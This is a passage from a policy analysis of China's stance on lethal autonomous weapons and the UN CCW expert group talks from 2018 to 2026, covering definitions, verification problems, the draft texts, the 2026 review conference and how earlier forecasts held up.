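Critics say this definition exempts almost every real weapon. Kania argued that, under such a standard, a highly autonomous weapon would escape the ban if it had a failsafe or could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, added that the definition excludes the weapons most militaries, including China's, are developing, and that no military seems to want a weapon it cannot stop. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already break the rule of distinction, so a further ban would achieve little. More recently, Mako criticized the requirement that a weapon have all five features at once, which China kept in a 2022 working paper.

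China's military already had a much broader concept. Its official 2011 dictionary defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition easily meets that definition.

Kania suspects that China wanted credit for supporting a ban, and perhaps a way to pressure the United States, while it kept building autonomous weapons. On 13 April 2018, the day the Chinese delegation called for a ban on use, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The timing is suggestive, but the effect of the definition is much clearer than the motive. Kania also thinks China's military is unlikely to release weapons it could not control, because its command culture is so centralized that it hesitates to give even its own people much independence.

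Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE who did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in its economic policy, science, defence and diplomacy, rather than to a single plan to deceive.

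The delegates have a point, since a ban can be useful even if it comes before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as the ban on blinding lasers did. But their reply defends only the second feature. If the worry is the lack of human oversight, it is unclear why the ban should cover only indiscriminate weapons, or why an off switch should exempt a weapon that nobody is watching.

Long and Xu's version is better than the official one because it leaves out indiscriminate effect and evolution. Their ban could therefore cover a weapon that reliably attacks only soldiers and does not learn. But they keep the third feature, that the weapon cannot be terminated once started, which is the main reason their ban misses the loitering munition. The 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS is more sensible. It characterizes LAWS much as the ICRC does, and recommends that states make sure they can deactivate them in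 time. Under this draft, an off switch is a safety measure, and a weapon that has one can still count as LAWS.

### Research and verification

Long and Xu want to ban the development of fully autonomous weapons without restricting the research that supports it. This is possible in principle, since the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons but lets factories work with toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. A similar rule for these weapons could allow work on image recognition and navigation, and apply only once engineers build those technologies into a weapon that attacks without human control.

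However, the supporting research includes nearly all the difficult work. According to Kania, Long and Xu's university has a laboratory for precision guidance and automatic target recognition. A team could legally spend years teaching a drone to find, track and aim at vehicles, as long as a person confirmed each shot. Removing the confirmation might then take an engineer an afternoon. A ban on development would still have some value, because it would stop states from openly testing and training with the finished weapon, and armies dislike relying on equipment they haven't practised with. But a state could stay very close to having the weapon without breaking the treaty, especially if it followed Long and Xu's advice to keep developing military AI in case the talks fail.

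This makes verification more important, but their proposal does not address a difficulty they had already explained, that identical software can be harmless or deadly depending on how someone connects it. Making responsibility follow the chain of command settles who should answer for an attack, but it gives an inspector no way to check whether a person approved it.

Clear responsibility could still help indirectly. The ICRC argued that a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable may be criminally liable for the war crimes that follow. Many Chinese researchers likewise place the main responsibility on those who use the weapon, according to the ICRC blog post. An officer who expects to be blamed for a malfunction has good reason to insist on tests, keep records and leave a person in charge. But the officer's own government would usually investigate, and it would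 be reluctant to announce that it had broken a treaty.

Tamper-proof records of who authorized each attack would come closer to solving the problem if foreign inspectors could check them afterwards. But armies would have to reveal sensitive details of their operations, and the records would cover only a weapon's past behavior, so inspectors could not tell whether its owner had a second version of the software ready for a war.

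## China's position and the UN talks, 2021 to 2026

In the two years after Long and Xu's article, China's government set out its own selective ban. It resembles theirs in several ways, but China first published its criteria in 2018, so the resemblance is not evidence that Long and Xu influenced the government. They could just as easily have borrowed from the government.

### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

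At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, presented a position paper on regulating the military uses of AI in general. Li called on countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority, the South China Morning Post reported. Long and Xu had also worried about an arms race. But such restraint would be hard to verify, since a government that builds AI weapons can nearly always say it is only catching up.

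China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022) was more specific. It divides these weapons into two classes. Weapons in the *unacceptable* class have the five traits from the 2018 definition: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. China suggested, as it had in 2016, that states use the protocol against blinding lasers as a model.

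China holds that *acceptable* weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. It takes this to mean that people can use the weapons safely and reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. China does not require a person to approve each target.

Some weapons fit neither class. One example is a torpedo that lies on the seabed and that its crew cannot recall. If it reliably attacks only warships and doesn't learn, it lacks two of the five traits and so is not unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either because nobody can suspend it. A loitering munition has the same problem once an enemy jams its radio link.

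China did not say what should happen to such weapons. Its scheme would be stricter than Long and Xu's if states had to ban everything that fails the test for acceptable weapons, but much weaker if they had to ban only weapons with all five traits. China seems to favour the weaker version. It warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence, and it wanted each country to choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons. It also said that the traits of unacceptable weapons were not limited to these five, and adding traits would narrow a ban that covered only weapons with every trait on the list.

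Like Long and Xu, China wanted a legal instrument that would ban only weapons outside human control. It also asked the GGE to distinguish weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment, but proposed no rule based on the distinction.

The differences are mostly about how much a state would have to give up. Long and Xu require only the first three traits, and they would ban development as well as use. The blinding-laser protocol bans using and transferring the weapons but not developing them, so a treaty that copied it would leave out Long and Xu's ban on development. China asked for "self-restraint" in research and development but did not propose verification, which Long and Xu had wanted.

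### The GGE's draft

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked the GGE to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on this. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

The December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS deals separately with three of the traits that China had combined:

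- It prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, whatever their other features.
- States should be able to deactivate LAWS in time, or the weapons should destroy or disable themselves.
- LAWS should not be able to change their mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

This is a big change because each of the three problems now matters by itself. Besides covering use, the draft would require states not to manufacture or stockpile LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which goes part of the way towards Long and Xu's ban on development.

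Support for a treaty was growing. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a group that monitors disarmament talks. In November, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging the GGE to finish its work. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

That October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had told the UN that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, explains that China wants states to agree first on a working characterization of LAWS and on what the rules should cover. In late November, China's *Working paper* (2025) called for progress as soon as possible and for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but did not mention a ban. China also published a white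 paper on arms control that month, and in March 2026 its defence ministry made a statement on human primacy in military AI.

Mako thinks China's version of human primacy is closer to having a human on the loop, supervising the weapon, than to requiring human approval for every attack. This fits China's 2022 test for acceptable weapons. But the test's requirement that a weapon can be suspended "at any time" is demanding, arguably more so than the GGE's, which would accept a weapon that shuts itself down. If China applied the test strictly, it could not let a weapon keep searching for targets after losing contact with its operator. Other states cannot tell whether China is this strict, because it reveals so little about its weapon reviews.

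### The dispute over "designed to kill"

The GGE's last session under this mandate began on 31 August 2026. The group spent much of the first day discussing how to characterize LAWS, and the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows unusually clearly what China wanted.

Under the draft, a weapon could still count as a LAWS even if a person had set a general target profile for it. For example, an army might send a loitering munition to destroy any tank it finds in a valley over the next six hours, leaving the munition to select the individual tank. China asked the group to delete this sentence from the draft because it considered the wording vague and thought it might cover ordinary missiles. China also wanted the text to say that LAWS are *designed* to kill people.

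Either change could have put the munition outside the paragraph's scope. Without the sentence on target profiles, its owner could argue that a human had intervened by choosing tanks as the target. If the text referred to design, the owner could argue that engineers had built it to destroy vehicles and that the crew's deaths were incidental. Pakistan called the sentence on profiles the heart of the paragraph, because the group worried most about weapons that choose their own targets within a broad profile. Switzerland objected that the word "designed" would shift attention from what a weapon can do to what its makers say it is for.

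China had a fair point about missiles, because many existing ones find their target in the last stage of flight, and a characterization that included all of them would be useless. But the draft already excluded weapons whose users had chosen the specific target, so it could exclude most of these missiles without China's deletion.

Russia, the United States and India also wanted a narrower text, so China's views on lethality were fairly ordinary among the major military powers. Russia wanted the text to refer to causing a person's death, and the United States and India wanted the words "with lethal force". The United States also objected to part of the language on target profiles.

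On 4 September, according to another automatic UN transcript, the chair stated the group's understanding that the characterization depends on what a system can do. The group had not adopted proposals to base it on what the system was designed to do. A system still counts as a LAWS if a person chooses only a class of targets and the system picks among them, so the tank-hunting munition is included.

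The group adopted its report by consensus that night. Under the final text, a LAWS is a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. The definition excludes cases where the people carrying out the attack decide both the specific target and the timing. Brazil had asked for a similar condition on timing, because a munition that circles for hours may attack in circumstances its operator never foresaw.

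China got a reference to lethality but not to design, and it failed to remove the rule on target profiles, but it still accepted the report. A week later, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, its delegation welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work. This is some evidence of flexibility, though a non-binding text is easier to accept.

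Other parts of the report became weaker. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft had prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit. According to the ICRC, a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not included in the final text.

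The wording on human control also changed. In December the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by September delegations were discussing "control and human judgement". The later phrase doesn't clearly require the control itself to be human. Britain preferred it because states control their systems through many measures, while only a person can exercise legal judgement. The report still requires a responsible human chain of command, so the change may matter little in practice, but the new wording would better suit a state that wanted to rely on automated safeguards.

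### The Seventh Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. States endorsed the GGE's elements and extended its work to 2028, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The fullest account is a Japanese newspaper article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which draws on the adopted final document and the competing proposals.

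| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

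The United States argued that states could adopt a non-binding document at once and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states that wanted a protocol in 2027 replied that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes instead of discussing them again.

The decision is still a step forward. Until 2026 the GGE only had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument itself. Its report must also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. But any state can still block that recommendation, and the conference could not even agree on its agenda or rules of procedure.

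The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, judged it similarly. Both seem right if the aim was a treaty soon. For a state that wants to keep the major powers in the talks, the outcome is better than a breakdown. The United States, Russia and China have now accepted a common description of the weapons.

### Two readings of China's conduct

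One reading is that China really wants limits, but only in an agreement that includes its rivals. It has supported a ban of some kind since 2018. Its support in principle for a treaty sets it apart from Russia, which told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and from the United States, which opposes binding rules. China's insistence on consensus also fits this reading, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and China would gain little from a treaty that restricted its own weapons but not American ones.

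The other reading is that China verbally supports a ban while keeping its options open. Mako calls China's stance comfortable and nearly free of risk, and argues that its narrow threshold for a ban helps keep states divided. China's August 2026 proposals also support this reading because they would have removed some of the most realistic autonomous weapons from the discussion.

China's refusal to join a declaration at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, is weaker evidence. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation promoted "human-centered" military AI there. China has long said that the CCW is the right place to discuss LAWS, and the summit was about military AI more broadly, so promoting that principle without signing the declaration was not necessarily hypocritical. The United States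 declined too, so neither government had to worry about giving its main rival an advantage.

The best test so far came after states agreed on a working characterization, one of the conditions China had set for negotiating. Less than two months later, on 29 October 2026, a UN committee voted on a resolution calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. China abstained, as it had in 2025. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it.

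This favours the sceptics, but not decisively. The characterization was explicitly provisional, and the ICRC noted that the GGE had not agreed on what exactly to prohibit or restrict. China could reasonably say that states had met only half of its condition. But states usually settle what a treaty should prohibit by negotiating, so if China requires full agreement on that first, conditions may never be mature. The 2028 recommendation will be a harder test, because China will have to accept a binding protocol, oppose it, or let another state block it.

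### How the forecasts turned out

Xu and Long's 2019 forecast of a working definition came true seven years later. The agreed text serves as a working definition, although several delegations insisted in 2026 that it is a characterization and not a definition. The text is broader than the approach Long and Xu took in 2020.

The forecast that states would look for ways to build ethics into weapons has been less accurate. Neither the GGE's December 2025 draft nor China's 2022 paper relies on machines that make moral judgments. The GGE left ethical considerations to the people in the chain of command. China gave priority to ethical norms, but these would guide the people and countries that develop and use the weapons.

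Legal review is a partial success, because the GGE's report refers to it but there is still no international mechanism for carrying it out. Turkey, which is not a party to the treaty that contains Article 36, stated for the record on 4 September that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

States have not suspended deployment, which seems to be increasing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in August 2026 that reports of autonomous weapons being used or tested on the battlefield were increasing. A suspension would now require armies to withdraw equipment they may already rely on, which is much harder than agreeing not to introduce it.

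The additional CCW protocol that Long and Xu proposed in 2020 does not exist either. It is still possible, because the GGE has to make a recommendation on it in 2028, but the states that matter most might not join. Even the blinding-laser protocol, which covers a weapon few armies wanted, had 111 parties in May 2026, compared with 128 for the CCW itself.

Liu's forecast of non-binding norms has proved the most accurate. By December 2026 states had produced the guiding principles of 2019 and the elements of 2026 but no binding treaty on LAWS. Liu's reason was that the major powers had too much to gain from the weapons, which is also consistent with American and Russian opposition to new law. It explains China's abstentions less well, since a government that simply wanted the weapons could have voted no.
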